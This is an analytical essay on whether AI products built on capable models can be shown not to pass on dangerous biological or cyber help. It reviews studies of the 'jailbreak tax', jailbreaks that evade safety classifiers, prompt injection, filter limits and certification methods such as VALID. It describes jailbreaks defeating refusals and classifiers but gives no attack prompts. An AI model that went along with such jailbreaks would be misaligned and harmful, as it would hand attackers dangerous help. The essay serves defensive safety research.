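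Jailbreaks often make a request longer or harder to understand, which may make the model's answer worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If it were large, a product could retain the underlying model's hazardous capabilities and still give attackers little practical help.

Four Anthropic researchers tested this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of multiple-choice questions that test biological knowledge and scientific reasoning. They tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would. They defined the relative loss as

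relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

On the set that required the most reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 64.6% to an average of 39.1% under the jailbreaks, a relative loss of about 39%. Its average loss over all five sets was 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% when it had the maximum time to think.

Most of that 7.7% loss comes from one set of questions about planning DNA cloning work, where Opus 4.6 fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. Even under the jailbreaks, it outscored an unhindered Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. The performance loss from jailbreaks therefore falls mostly on weaker models, which are less dangerous to begin with.

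Jailbreaks may interfere more with long tasks than with questions. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals a series of open-ended biology tasks, in which it could use tools and delegate work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks cut its scores by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the question sets, Opus 4.6 lost 8% to 15%. Some of the jailbreaks adapted poorly to open-ended tasks, and Zhu and colleagues expect that a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the model's ability. The experiment can't support a precise figure for the loss on long tasks.

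The findings affect how a developer can argue that a model is safe to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might want to claim in a safety case that anyone who gets past the safeguards will receive answers too poor to help. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this claim because the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking shrinks as models improve, so a safety case written for one model could fail for its successor. An average over 28 jailbreaks also understates the danger, because an attacker needs only the best one. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the strongest jailbreak in the study, which also got past Anthropic's safety classifiers in at least 92% of trials on the protected models. Versions that evaded the classifiers better did not make the answers worse.

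The advice is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest. A large jailbreak tax would make the company's models easier to defend as safe. However, the study covers only Anthropic's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat the company's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones and assumed that the losses would be similar.

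### Harmful requests through a real product

Lei and colleagues tested models inside narrow roles but asked only harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues measured how well jailbroken models answer, without building them into a product. Neither study shows how often a person could get useful help with a biological or cyber attack from a product such as an airline's help desk.

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this may signal that its other safeguards could fail too. The link is plausible, but they did not test it, and a model that answers forbidden questions about recipes might still refuse dangerous ones about pathogens. The Zhu results probably carry over better, since a system prompt doesn't remove knowledge from the model. However, a product that cuts its replies short could still make long answers less useful.

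Zhang and colleagues came closest to a combined test when they examined 199 popular applications on four platforms. They found that 178, or 89.45%, could perform tasks from more than 15 categories or would carry out malicious tasks. This figure mixes harmless versatility with harm, so by itself it reveals little about danger. The more telling result is that 17 applications carried out malicious tasks when asked plainly, which means that neither the product's purpose nor the model's refusals stopped the request.

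Individuals can build such applications from a short description, and many do so with little care, so the results may make a large company's help desk look weaker than it is. The underlying models might also have complied with the same requests outside any product. And an application can carry out a malicious task without giving the expert help that would make an attack more likely to succeed. Still, the study shows that purpose-built products already in use sometimes comply with harmful requests.

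Multiplying the failure rates of a product's limits and its model's refusals could greatly underestimate the remaining risk, because it assumes that the two fail independently. If an airline's limits stopped 95% of disguised requests and the model's refusals stopped 95% of dangerous ones, only one attempt in 400 would get through both under that assumption. But in a product that relies on its system prompt, the same model applies both, and an input that makes it ignore one set of rules may make it ignore the other. The experiment with GPT-5.3-Codex also shows that adding instructions can weaken existing refusals. Finding the true rate would require putting the same dangerous requests to a model with and without a product around it.

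## Why can a product's specification not bound the hazard?

Testing a product against its specification can't *bound* a pass-through hazard, meaning it can't show that the chance of dangerous help stays below a stated limit. An airline could write down what its help desk is for and test whether it behaves accordingly, much as engineers do to make aircraft and cars safe. This method suits faults such as wrong answers about refunds. But tests on ordinary messages don't measure how the product responds to an attacker, who can send any message.

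### How engineers work from a specification

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, list the steps by which engineers make a critical system safe. For an autopilot, the engineers:

1. describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the people involved
2. state what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range
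3. look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command
4. write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set acceptable failure rates
5. check that these requirements deal with every hazard
6. specify how the system will work
7. build it and check that it meets the requirements
8. put the argument and the evidence together in a safety case.

Step 5 is *validation* and step 7 is *verification*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains validation with the question "did I build the right system?" and verification with "did I build the system right?"

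*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates steps 3 and 4 with a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To reduce this hazard, the system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument picks up, locate each one to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start. Another hazard is a false alarm that sends firefighters to the wrong place, so the system must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Engineers can test all these requirements against records of real fires.

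The method has a good record in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all modern aircraft failures have come from validation, where engineers overlooked a hazard or misjudged the environment, and none from verification. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

An airline that followed these steps for its help desk would probably list wrong refunds, invented promises and leaked personal data as hazards. It could easily leave out help with a biological weapon, because that hazard comes from an ability that the airline never asked for and that has nothing to do with refunds or luggage.

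The model's developer can't easily do the work instead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that steps 1 to 5 are difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it, and they leave those steps to the product builders. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for anyone, because engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model works.

### Harm from a system that works as intended

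Early safety engineering concentrated on breakdowns, such as a sticking valve. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how automation led engineers to also ask whether a system is safe when it does what its designers intended. Car makers call this the *safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a function's specification or performance. For instance, an automated car may misread its surroundings even though none of its parts has broken.

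A pass-through hazard can occur without any malfunction, since a model that gives accurate help with an attack isn't broken. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against treating a system as safe because it meets its specification. For example, an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn also needs a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. Similarly, requiring the help desk to answer passengers accurately and politely does not stop it from giving an attacker the same help.

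The car standard covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car assists with the driving. However, ISO excludes *feature abuse*, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. A draft of the standard in GlobalSpec's catalogue gives the example of using a substitute hand to fool a system that checks whether the driver is holding the wheel. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats, because car makers have a separate standard for them.

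By these categories, a passenger's request to the help desk for a recipe is foreseeable misuse, while a disguised request for help with a weapon is closer to feature abuse or a cyber attack. A builder that adopted only the car industry's safety standard would therefore leave out the most dangerous users.

Adopting the security standard as well might not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. An attacker using the airline's help desk manipulates the product to harm people elsewhere. The airline's own computers and data may be undamaged, so a security review limited to threats to the airline could miss the problem, as could a safety review limited to well-meaning users.

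The two kinds of review can work together. Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, imagines an automated car whose safety case addresses every hazard its engineers have identified. An attacker who gets past the checks on software updates could still alter how the car perceives its surroundings, and so defeat the safety case. Zhao recommends keeping safety and security distinct while studying how a failure in one affects the other. For the help desk, this would mean adding a deliberate attacker to the list of users at step 1.

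### Parts without a known product

Engineers have long dealt with parts whose final use they don't know. The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, allows a supplier to develop a *safety element out of context*, which is a part that the supplier analyses before it knows which vehicle the part will go into. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, explains that the supplier develops the part for an assumed context, and whoever later builds it into a vehicle must check that the assumptions hold. The paper proposes a written contract that guarantees certain behaviour from the part if its surroundings meet certain conditions.

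Hazard analysis can be difficult even for simple parts. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* gives the example of a flat electric motor for cars, on which one of its authors advised. A car might have a motor on each wheel, one on each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors at the rear only. The analysis had to cover every arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing one actual car.

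A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. Its developer could perhaps guarantee that it won't give dangerous help if users only ask about travel. That guarantee is of little value to an airline that runs its help desk on the model, because the airline can't control what people type. It needs a guarantee that covers whatever users write, including jailbreaks.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish *downstream* safety, which studies a particular application, from *upstream* safety, which studies a model's general abilities. They give good reasons to work downstream. On this view, nobody can judge a capability's benefit or risk without knowing its application. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can grip a frail person. In a factory, the same robot may mainly need a reliable way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomous functions before they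 start work. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms.

But downstream engineers also recognise *particular risks*, in which one failure has consequences far beyond the part that failed. When an aircraft engine bursts, the aircraft loses thrust, and the debris can also cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and two colleagues suggest treating a model's ability to help with biological or cyber attacks as a particular risk. Habli and colleagues, a group that includes all three, later concluded that such capabilities are a concern in any application. They want developers to establish with high confidence that models don't exhibit the most worrying behaviours, and to assess the remaining risk once the application is known.

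A model can't cause a biological attack by itself, because harm also requires a person with hostile intent and the resources to use what the model provides. This is a good argument against equating a capability with harm. But it doesn't help an airline write a better specification for a help desk built on the model, because the airline can't control the intentions or resources of the people who contact the help desk.

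### Defining where the product may operate

Khlaaf proposes that builders define an *operational design domain* for each application, the conditions in which the system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in heavy rain. Without such a domain, Khlaaf argues, evaluating the risks of a general model is "intractable" because it has too many applications. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

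In Khlaaf's scheme, a builder would describe the application, its users, the ways into the system and the assets that need protection, then assess the risks of each intended use separately. This is good advice for an airline that wants to find ordinary faults. It might also lead the builder to think about attackers, since it requires considering who uses the system and how.

It is hard to keep a help desk's inputs inside the domain. A car maker can prevent automated driving from starting in places where it would be unsafe, but the help desk has to receive a message before it can decide whether the message is about travel. It makes that decision with the same model or with filters that can also fail. Attackers also search for weaknesses in the help desk, a problem that bad weather doesn't pose for a car. Khlaaf presents the domain partly as a way to find out how a system might escape its limits.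 It can do that for the help desk, but writing it down doesn't keep an attacker within it.

### Ordinary messages and chosen messages

Let D be the set of inputs within a product's purpose and X the set of all possible inputs. An input here is everything the model receives from a user over a whole conversation. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so let h(x) be the probability that the product responds to input x with dangerous help. Applied to this hazard, an ordinary specification requires that

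h(x) is acceptably small for every x in D.

Bounding the hazard requires that

h(x) ≤ δ for every x in X,

where δ is the highest probability that society would tolerate. The specification leaves open what happens outside D. A product can meet it perfectly and still have some input in the rest of X for which h(x) is close to 1.

Tests don't even establish that the specification holds throughout D. They estimate the average of h(x) over the kind of messages that the testers used. Suppose that a builder tries 10,000 messages from ordinary passengers and finds no dangerous answers. (The figures in this example and the ones below are illustrative.) If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent tests would be (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

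p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

The builder can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 similar messages would produce a dangerous answer. That is a fairly weak result, because a help desk that received a million such messages a year could still give about 300 dangerous answers. McDermid and colleagues give one failure in a million operations or hours, or less, as a possible target for safety-critical systems. Showing a rate of one in a million this way would take about three million tests without a failure.

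The tests give no upper bound for messages that an attacker chooses. Suppose that only one message in a billion would get past the product's safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knew that message could send it every time. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, Qwen-3 235B answered about a hundred times as many off-topic questions when they were reworded to look like part of its job.

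An attacker can also keep trying. Even if the limit of 0.0003 applied to each of the attacker's messages, 10,000 independent attempts could give up to a 95% chance of at least one success. The airline might close the account long before then, but the attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts.

One reason is that software fails differently from hardware. Khlaaf points out that the standard methods for estimating hardware reliability assume random failures, such as radiation damage to a component. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and can be removed only by changing it. An attacker who finds conditions that cause such a failure can often recreate them, so the failure rate among ordinary users is a poor predictor of the attacker's chances.

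A builder should test attacks as well as ordinary messages, but the results apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and no one can test every possible message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but nonsense might still affect a model.

Nuclear engineers also face an unlimited range of possible events, so they design for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami or the largest object that might crash into a reactor building. A building that withstands the largest impact should also withstand smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying this approach for AI, but warn that it may be hard to list enough worst cases to cover the possibilities. Jailbreaks have no obvious order of size, so a product that resists a very elaborate one may still fail against a simpler one. Without a mathematical certificate that the model stays within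 its domain, the builder can only test the product against a sample of attacks.

### Requests that look alike

The airline can at least put every dangerous request outside D. The biology tutor and the coding assistant can't, because the subjects they must cover are too close to the dangerous material. If the specification allows those subjects, it permits some dangerous help, and if it forbids them, the product can't do its job.

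More precise wording helps only when harmful and legitimate requests look different. A student and an attacker may ask the tutor the same question about how a virus infects cells. A programmer checking their company's code and an intruder with a stolen copy may both ask the coding assistant to find its most serious flaw. A product that receives only the text has no basis for treating identical messages differently.

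Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who send the tutor a particular question intend to cause harm. The tutor can either answer all 1,000 and help one attacker, or refuse them all and turn away 999 legitimate users. If it answered a random half, it would turn away about 500 legitimate users and still have a 50% chance of helping the attacker. More testing would show how often the tutor answers the question, but not who the attackers are.

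Anthropic's classifier let through a grant application on smallpox's virus family. No one could tell from its wording whether the results would be used for medicine or for weapons.

A builder can reduce the ambiguity by finding out more about its users. A university that offers the tutor only to enrolled students knows who they are and what they study, while the operator of a public website may know nothing about its visitors. This information changes the odds that a given question comes from an attacker, but it doesn't rule an attacker out. It would also be odd for an airline to require such information from passengers who want to ask about luggage.

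### One attacker and a thousand products

Bloomfield and Rushby say that complex systems can fail because their boundaries are drawn too narrowly. An airline's specification for its help desk covers only that product, but an attacker can choose among all the products built on the same model and needs only one of them to fail.

Suppose that 1,000 products each block a particular attempt with probability 0.99, independently of one another. The probability that at least one fails is

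1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.99996.

On average, ten of the products would fail, even though every builder could truthfully report that its product blocks 99% of such attempts. To reduce the chance of any failure to 1%, each product would have to block about 99.999% of them, failing a thousandth as often. The standard the help desk needs to meet therefore depends on how many other products exist. An airline can't work out that standard from its own product, and it changes whenever another company launches one.

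Failures in separate systems can be linked rather than independent. McDermid and colleagues describe *common cause* failures, in which one problem, such as a flood, disables several systems together. In *common mode* failures, several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. Products built on one model share its weights and trained refusals, so they may be vulnerable to both kinds of failure.

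At the other extreme, all 1,000 products rely on the same safeguard, so an attempt has a 1% chance of working in all of them and a 99% chance of working in none. A single attempt is then much less likely to work in at least one product than if the products failed independently. But an attacker who tried 100 different methods, each with an independent 1% chance of defeating the shared safeguard, would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked in every product.

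These figures are illustrative. Actual products fall somewhere between the extremes, because the refusals they share may fail together while their filters and instructions vary. The calculation also leaves out the time and money an attacker would spend trying hundreds of products. But if the attacker tried each product only once, each builder would have only one suspicious message to notice.

### Adding a rule against weapons help

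A builder can add the missing rule to the specification, stating that the product must never help anyone develop a weapon or attack a computer system. This closes the gap on paper, because the rule applies to every input in X. Adding it is also worthwhile because it puts the hazard on the builder's list, gives reviewers a reason to ask for evidence and may lead the builder to choose a safer design.

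The rule sets a goal but gives no way to check that the product meets it. Engineers can test the wildfire system by comparing its alarms with known fires, but the airline can't test its product against every way of asking for dangerous help, because it has no complete list. Makers of conventional safety-critical software can review its code and, in some cases, prove mathematically that it has certain properties. Khlaaf explains that many of these techniques don't carry over to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A builder that rents a model usually can't examine its weights either.

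The airline could instead require the developer to guarantee that the model will follow the rule, much as a car maker sets requirements for a supplier. The developer has more expertise and full access to the model, but it still faces the same unlimited range of inputs, and much of its evidence also comes from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that methods such as random testing and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail, give "very low confidence" when nobody understands in detail how the model works.

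McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to make targets more practical for systems with several safeguards. A developer could set a limit on how often attempts trigger or breach individual safeguards, since several would have to fail before anyone came to harm. Those rates are easier to measure than the rate of catastrophes. But to turn them into an overall probability of harm, the developer has to know how often the safeguards fail together, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume the failures are independent.

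Asking for a bound may seem unreasonable. Banks operate online even though none can prove that its website would withstand every possible attack. The lack of a proven limit also doesn't show that the help desk is dangerous, since the help desk might never give an attacker anything useful. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent seem very far from acceptable, but add that acceptability depends on the context of use.

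The comparison with banks works best for harm that someone can detect and repair. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a company can often restore its computers after an attack. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish harms that society can recover from and harms it can't undo, such as the loss of secret information. Once a product has delivered working instructions for a biological weapon, nobody can take them back. Ordinary monitoring and repair may therefore be enough for much cyber crime. But the tolerable failure rate for help with biological weapons is probably far lower than a builder could demonstrate by testing a product that answers in free text.

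## Can any product design guarantee that the hazard stays out?

Some product designs can guarantee that the hazard stays out. If an airline's help desk can show passengers only replies that the airline wrote and checked in advance, no passenger can get dangerous help from it, however capable the underlying model is. So not every product built on a hazardous model carries the hazard. But fixed replies give up much of what makes a language model useful. Designs that keep free text offer weaker guarantees, and the strongest of those guarantees depend on a second model that never learned the dangerous material.

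### Replies written in advance

Suppose the airline's staff write 64 numbered replies. The model receives the passenger's message and returns a number, and ordinary software displays the reply with that number. If the model returns anything else, the software displays a default reply, such as the service desk's phone number. A jailbreak could make the model pick the wrong reply, but the passenger would still get one of the 64.

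The airline can check all 64 replies the product can give, even though it can't test every input. If none of them is dangerous, h(x), the chance of dangerous help, is zero for every input x. A choice among 64 replies also carries only six bits of information, about as much as one typed character, so very little of the model's knowledge can reach the passenger.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a more flexible version that uses templates with gaps. An email assistant, for example, might have the template "[sender] requests a meeting on [date]". The builder can group past conversations to find which templates users need, then vet each template. Glukhov and colleagues argue that filters can't reliably judge from a text's meaning whether it is harmful. A list of approved templates avoids that judgement, because the product rejects everything not on the list.

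The guarantee still holds if the airline's booking system fills a gap with a departure time. But if the model writes the text itself, the gap can contain anything, and the builder has to check free text again.

The product also rejects many harmless replies. A passenger with an unusual problem, such as a cancelled connection while travelling with a dog, would get a general reply about cancellations. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a lookup table could replace the model if the builder also restricts inputs to an approved list and the model always responds to each input in the same way. If passengers can type anything, the model's remaining job is to work out what they want. That may be enough for a help desk that mostly handles a few dozen common questions, but not for a biology tutor, which has to explain a particular student's mistake, or a coding assistant, which has to write new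 programs.

### Restricted tools and quoted documents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs for a related problem, *prompt injection*, in which text that the model processes contains instructions that divert it from its task. In the strictest design, the *action selector*, the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order.

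Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this design to a furniture shop's chatbot. The shop lists the requests that an honest customer might make, and software checks whether each new message is similar enough to one of them. An attacker who fools the similarity check can still only trigger a listed request, which the shop has presumably made sure is safe. However, the chatbot also blocks honest requests that nobody thought to list. A classifier that only checks whether a message is about furniture would block fewer customers, but the researchers warn that attackers could exploit it.

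Another of their examples keeps more of the model's usefulness. A chatbot answers questions about a medicine by finding the relevant passages in the medicine's leaflet and displaying only those. Users therefore see only text from the leaflet, although a user could still manipulate the search so that it leaves out a warning. In a friendlier version, the model summarises the passages without receiving the user's question.

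A biology tutor could work the same way by quoting a vetted textbook. It would still help an attacker find the right page, but it couldn't apply the page to the attacker's own experiment or correct a faulty plan. These limits would remove much of the help that novices got from models in the computer-based biology trial, along with most of the tutoring.

Restricting only a product's tools achieves less, because an assistant with no tools can still write advice or code. The designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mainly prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions. The researchers judge that limiting a coding assistant's sensitive actions to trusted sources of code and documentation makes the product much less usable. This restriction also mostly protects the programmer from malicious documents and does little to stop a programmer who wants to harm others.

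### Why a filter can't offer the same guarantee

Unlike an approved list, a filter that lets free text through has to recognise danger. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They proved a similar result for filters on answers, which in some settings holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

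These theorems show that such models exist, which rules out a general proof that a fast filter can protect any model it is attached to. They don't give a failure rate for filters on any commercial model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The practical concern behind the theorems is that real filters are usually much weaker than the models they guard. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), filters must decide quickly and can't simulate long chains of reasoning, while the model may reason at length before it answers.

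The main theorem also requires the filter to accept a wide variety of innocent prompts. The theorem doesn't apply to the help desk with 64 replies because its builder gave up that variety.

### Replacing the general model with a narrow one

Instead of using a general-purpose model, the airline could train a small model only on text about travel. The first premise of the pass-through argument, that the dangerous capability lies in the model's weights, would then be false. A jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that the model never acquired. The small body of approved text used to train a narrow model is also easier to check than the filtered training data of a general model.

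Narrow models tend to perform worse at their tasks than more general ones. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) compared a narrow model with a more general one on an artificial task that included sorting numbers. The narrow model produced a valid sequence in 60% to 67% of attempts, and the general model in 91% to 93%. The general model was also larger, so its broader training may not account for the whole gap.

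Research on copyright has a similar shortage of good restricted models. Builders there want a model that has never been trained on protected books. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, tested openly licensed models for this purpose, and the largest to pass was Comma-7B, which is far less capable than the leading models. A model of that quality might handle questions about luggage allowances. A narrow model for the biology tutor would also need training text that covers viruses, and it would be hard to leave out everything useful to an attacker.

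### How domain certification works

Emde and colleagues try to combine the safety of a narrow model with the quality of a general one. The general model writes the answers, and a small *guide model*, trained only on text from the product's subject, determines which answers the product may return.

Both models work with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Emde and colleagues use these text probabilities to define two kinds of guarantee. Let M(y|x) be the probability that the product returns the text y in response to the prompt x.

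An *atomic certificate* covers one text. It is a number ε_y such that

M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A *domain certificate* covers a forbidden set F. It is a single number ε such that

M(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in F.

Both hold for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. F doesn't have to contain everything outside the product's subject. A builder can leave harmless nonsense that no attacker would want out of F, and might include love poems only because they use up computing time.

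Emde and colleagues call their method for obtaining these certificates VALID. It has four steps:

1. The general model L writes a candidate answer y to the prompt x.
2. Software calculates L(y|x), the probability that the general model gave to this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text. The guide does not receive the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, the product returns the answer. N is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is a threshold that the builder chooses.
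4. Otherwise the software discards the answer and returns to step 1. After T failed attempts, the product declines to answer.

With k = 2, for example, the general model's average probability per token may be at most four times the guide's. VALID therefore rejects answers that come easily to the general model but are very unlikely for the guide. The resulting guarantee is

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

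The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the general model writes y with probability L(y|x). If y fails the test in step 3, the product can't return it. If y passes, the test ensures that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the probability that the product returns y is at most T times that amount. This limit doesn't depend on x, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

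If a prompt makes the general model very likely to write a forbidden text, the ratio in step 3 is large and VALID rejects the text. To get the text accepted, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the general model *less* likely to write it.

### Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three subjects. The general model was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-2b for Shakespeare's plays and computer science news, and Meta's Llama-3-8B for medical questions. The guides were far smaller, with 34 million to 184 million parameters, and training the medical one took about two hours on eight high-end processors. The forbidden texts included film reviews, passages from an old Bible and general-knowledge answers on subjects such as geography.

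The researchers set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of texts within each subject. In all three subjects, 95% of the forbidden texts then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. For half the forbidden texts in the medical test, the certificate was at least 10²⁴ times lower than the general model's probability of writing the text in reply to an ordinary prompt.

The results varied more for forbidden texts that the general model had written itself. At the same rejection rate, the median improvement was larger, at about 10³³. But for a tenth of these texts, the certificate was at least 10⁸ times higher than the model's ordinary probability, so it showed no improvement.

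A domain certificate is harder to obtain because it depends on the worst text in the set. VALID achieved ε = 10⁻⁵ on the medical test while rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. Emde and colleagues also measured how much VALID lowered scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

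On a second set of medical questions, from the general knowledge test MMLU, the system scored 37.1% at ε = 1, which sets no limit for the worst text, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The guide had trained on PubMedQA and classed many of the MMLU questions as unfamiliar. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on similar questions would help, but the result suggests that a guide may learn the style of its training text as much as the subject. If an airline trained its guide on official travel policies, for example, VALID might reject good answers written in a chattier tone.

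Allowing more attempts makes the product less likely to reject good answers. In the medical test, allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the rate of wrong rejections but raised the bound only fivefold. The product then has to generate up to five answers to each question.

### The airline desk and the biology tutor

Two invented cases show when the bound is useful. In both, a dangerous text is N = 50 tokens long, the product makes T = 1 attempt, and the threshold is k = 2.

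The airline's guide was trained only on travel text, and it gives the dangerous text an average probability of 2⁻¹² per token, or about 1 in 4,000. The tutor's guide was trained on biology, which shares terms and phrasing with the dangerous text, so it gives that text an average of 2^(−1.5) per token, or about 1 in 3.

| | Airline desk | Biology tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's probability per token | 2⁻¹² | 2^(−1.5) |
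| G(y), for all 50 tokens | 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁵ |
| 2^(kN) · T | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Bound on M(y\|x) | 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 2²⁵ |

No prompt can make the airline's product return this text with a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The tutor's bound is about 34 million, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. With one attempt, the certificate is informative only if the guide's average probability per token is below 2^(−k), or one in four here. Longer texts make the airline's bound tighter and the tutor's even larger.

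The tutor's builder could lower k to 1, which would reduce the bound to 2⁻²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. But if the guide gives legitimate biology answers about the same probability as dangerous ones, a stricter threshold will also reject many legitimate answers. The guide can separate texts about weapons from texts about luggage because they look different, but it has little basis for separating a dangerous answer about viruses from a harmless one.

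Emde and colleagues didn't test this harder case. Their forbidden texts came from other subjects, so the experiments support using VALID for the airline desk but provide no evidence that it would work for the tutor.

### From one text to every dangerous text

Each certificate covers a single text, but an attacker could use any of a huge number of wordings. Emde and colleagues recommend a limit, ε, of about 10⁻⁹ for an example service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so a single text with that limit would appear less than once a year. If 1,000 texts each had the same limit, the certificates would allow up to 315 forbidden answers a year.

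Adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts of length N gives a limit on the whole set:

probability of any forbidden text ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F),

where G(F) is the probability that the guide, working alone, would write any of them. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes a guarantee of the same form for copyright, which limits the chance of infringement relative to a model that never had access to the protected work.

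In the airline example, 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰. To keep the total risk below one in a million, G(F) must be below about 2⁻¹²⁰. The guide may well be that safe, but nobody could confirm it by sampling, because that would take about 4 × 10³⁶ texts without a failure.

No one can calculate G(F) directly either, because no one can list every dangerous text. Emde and colleagues used a finite collection of examples instead, so their domain certificates strictly apply only to those examples. For a biological hazard, even a modest collection would be dangerous to compile and share.

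Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, it can also approve an answer that is acceptable for one question but wrong for another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly replies "Once a year" to a question about tax reports. VALID might accept the same reply to a question about how often to shower. To address this, they suggest training the general model to repeat the question's subject in its answer. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID wouldn't prevent ordinary mistakes about refunds.

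VALID leaves the general model's weights unchanged and limits the product to texts that a guide model without the dangerous knowledge might plausibly have written. If the guide learns the dangerous material, the guarantee weakens or disappears. A builder also needs the general model's probability for each answer, which the developer of a rented model may not provide.

### Certificates since 2025

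Copyright researchers have run into the problem of the biology tutor in practice. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a safe model, trained only on permissively licensed text, with a stronger one that may reproduce protected work. At each token, the combined output may move a limited distance from the safe model towards the stronger one. Vijayavallabh showed that these allowances add up over a long answer. At the setting that *Anchored Decoding* used, the total was so large that the method's guarantee ruled out none of the 758 protected passages in the test. In experiments with nine pairs of models, copying began only at settings where the guarantee already ruled nothing out.

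Vijayavallabh proposes a stricter alternative, in which the safe model writes n drafts and the product returns one of them. For any set of forbidden texts, the product's risk is at most n times the safe model's risk on the same prompt, however long the answer is. With 64 drafts, the multiplier is 64, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ in the VALID example, and that is small enough for sampling to be useful. If 19,200 drafts contain no forbidden text, the builder can be 95% confident that the product's risk is below 1% per answer, but only for the prompt tested.

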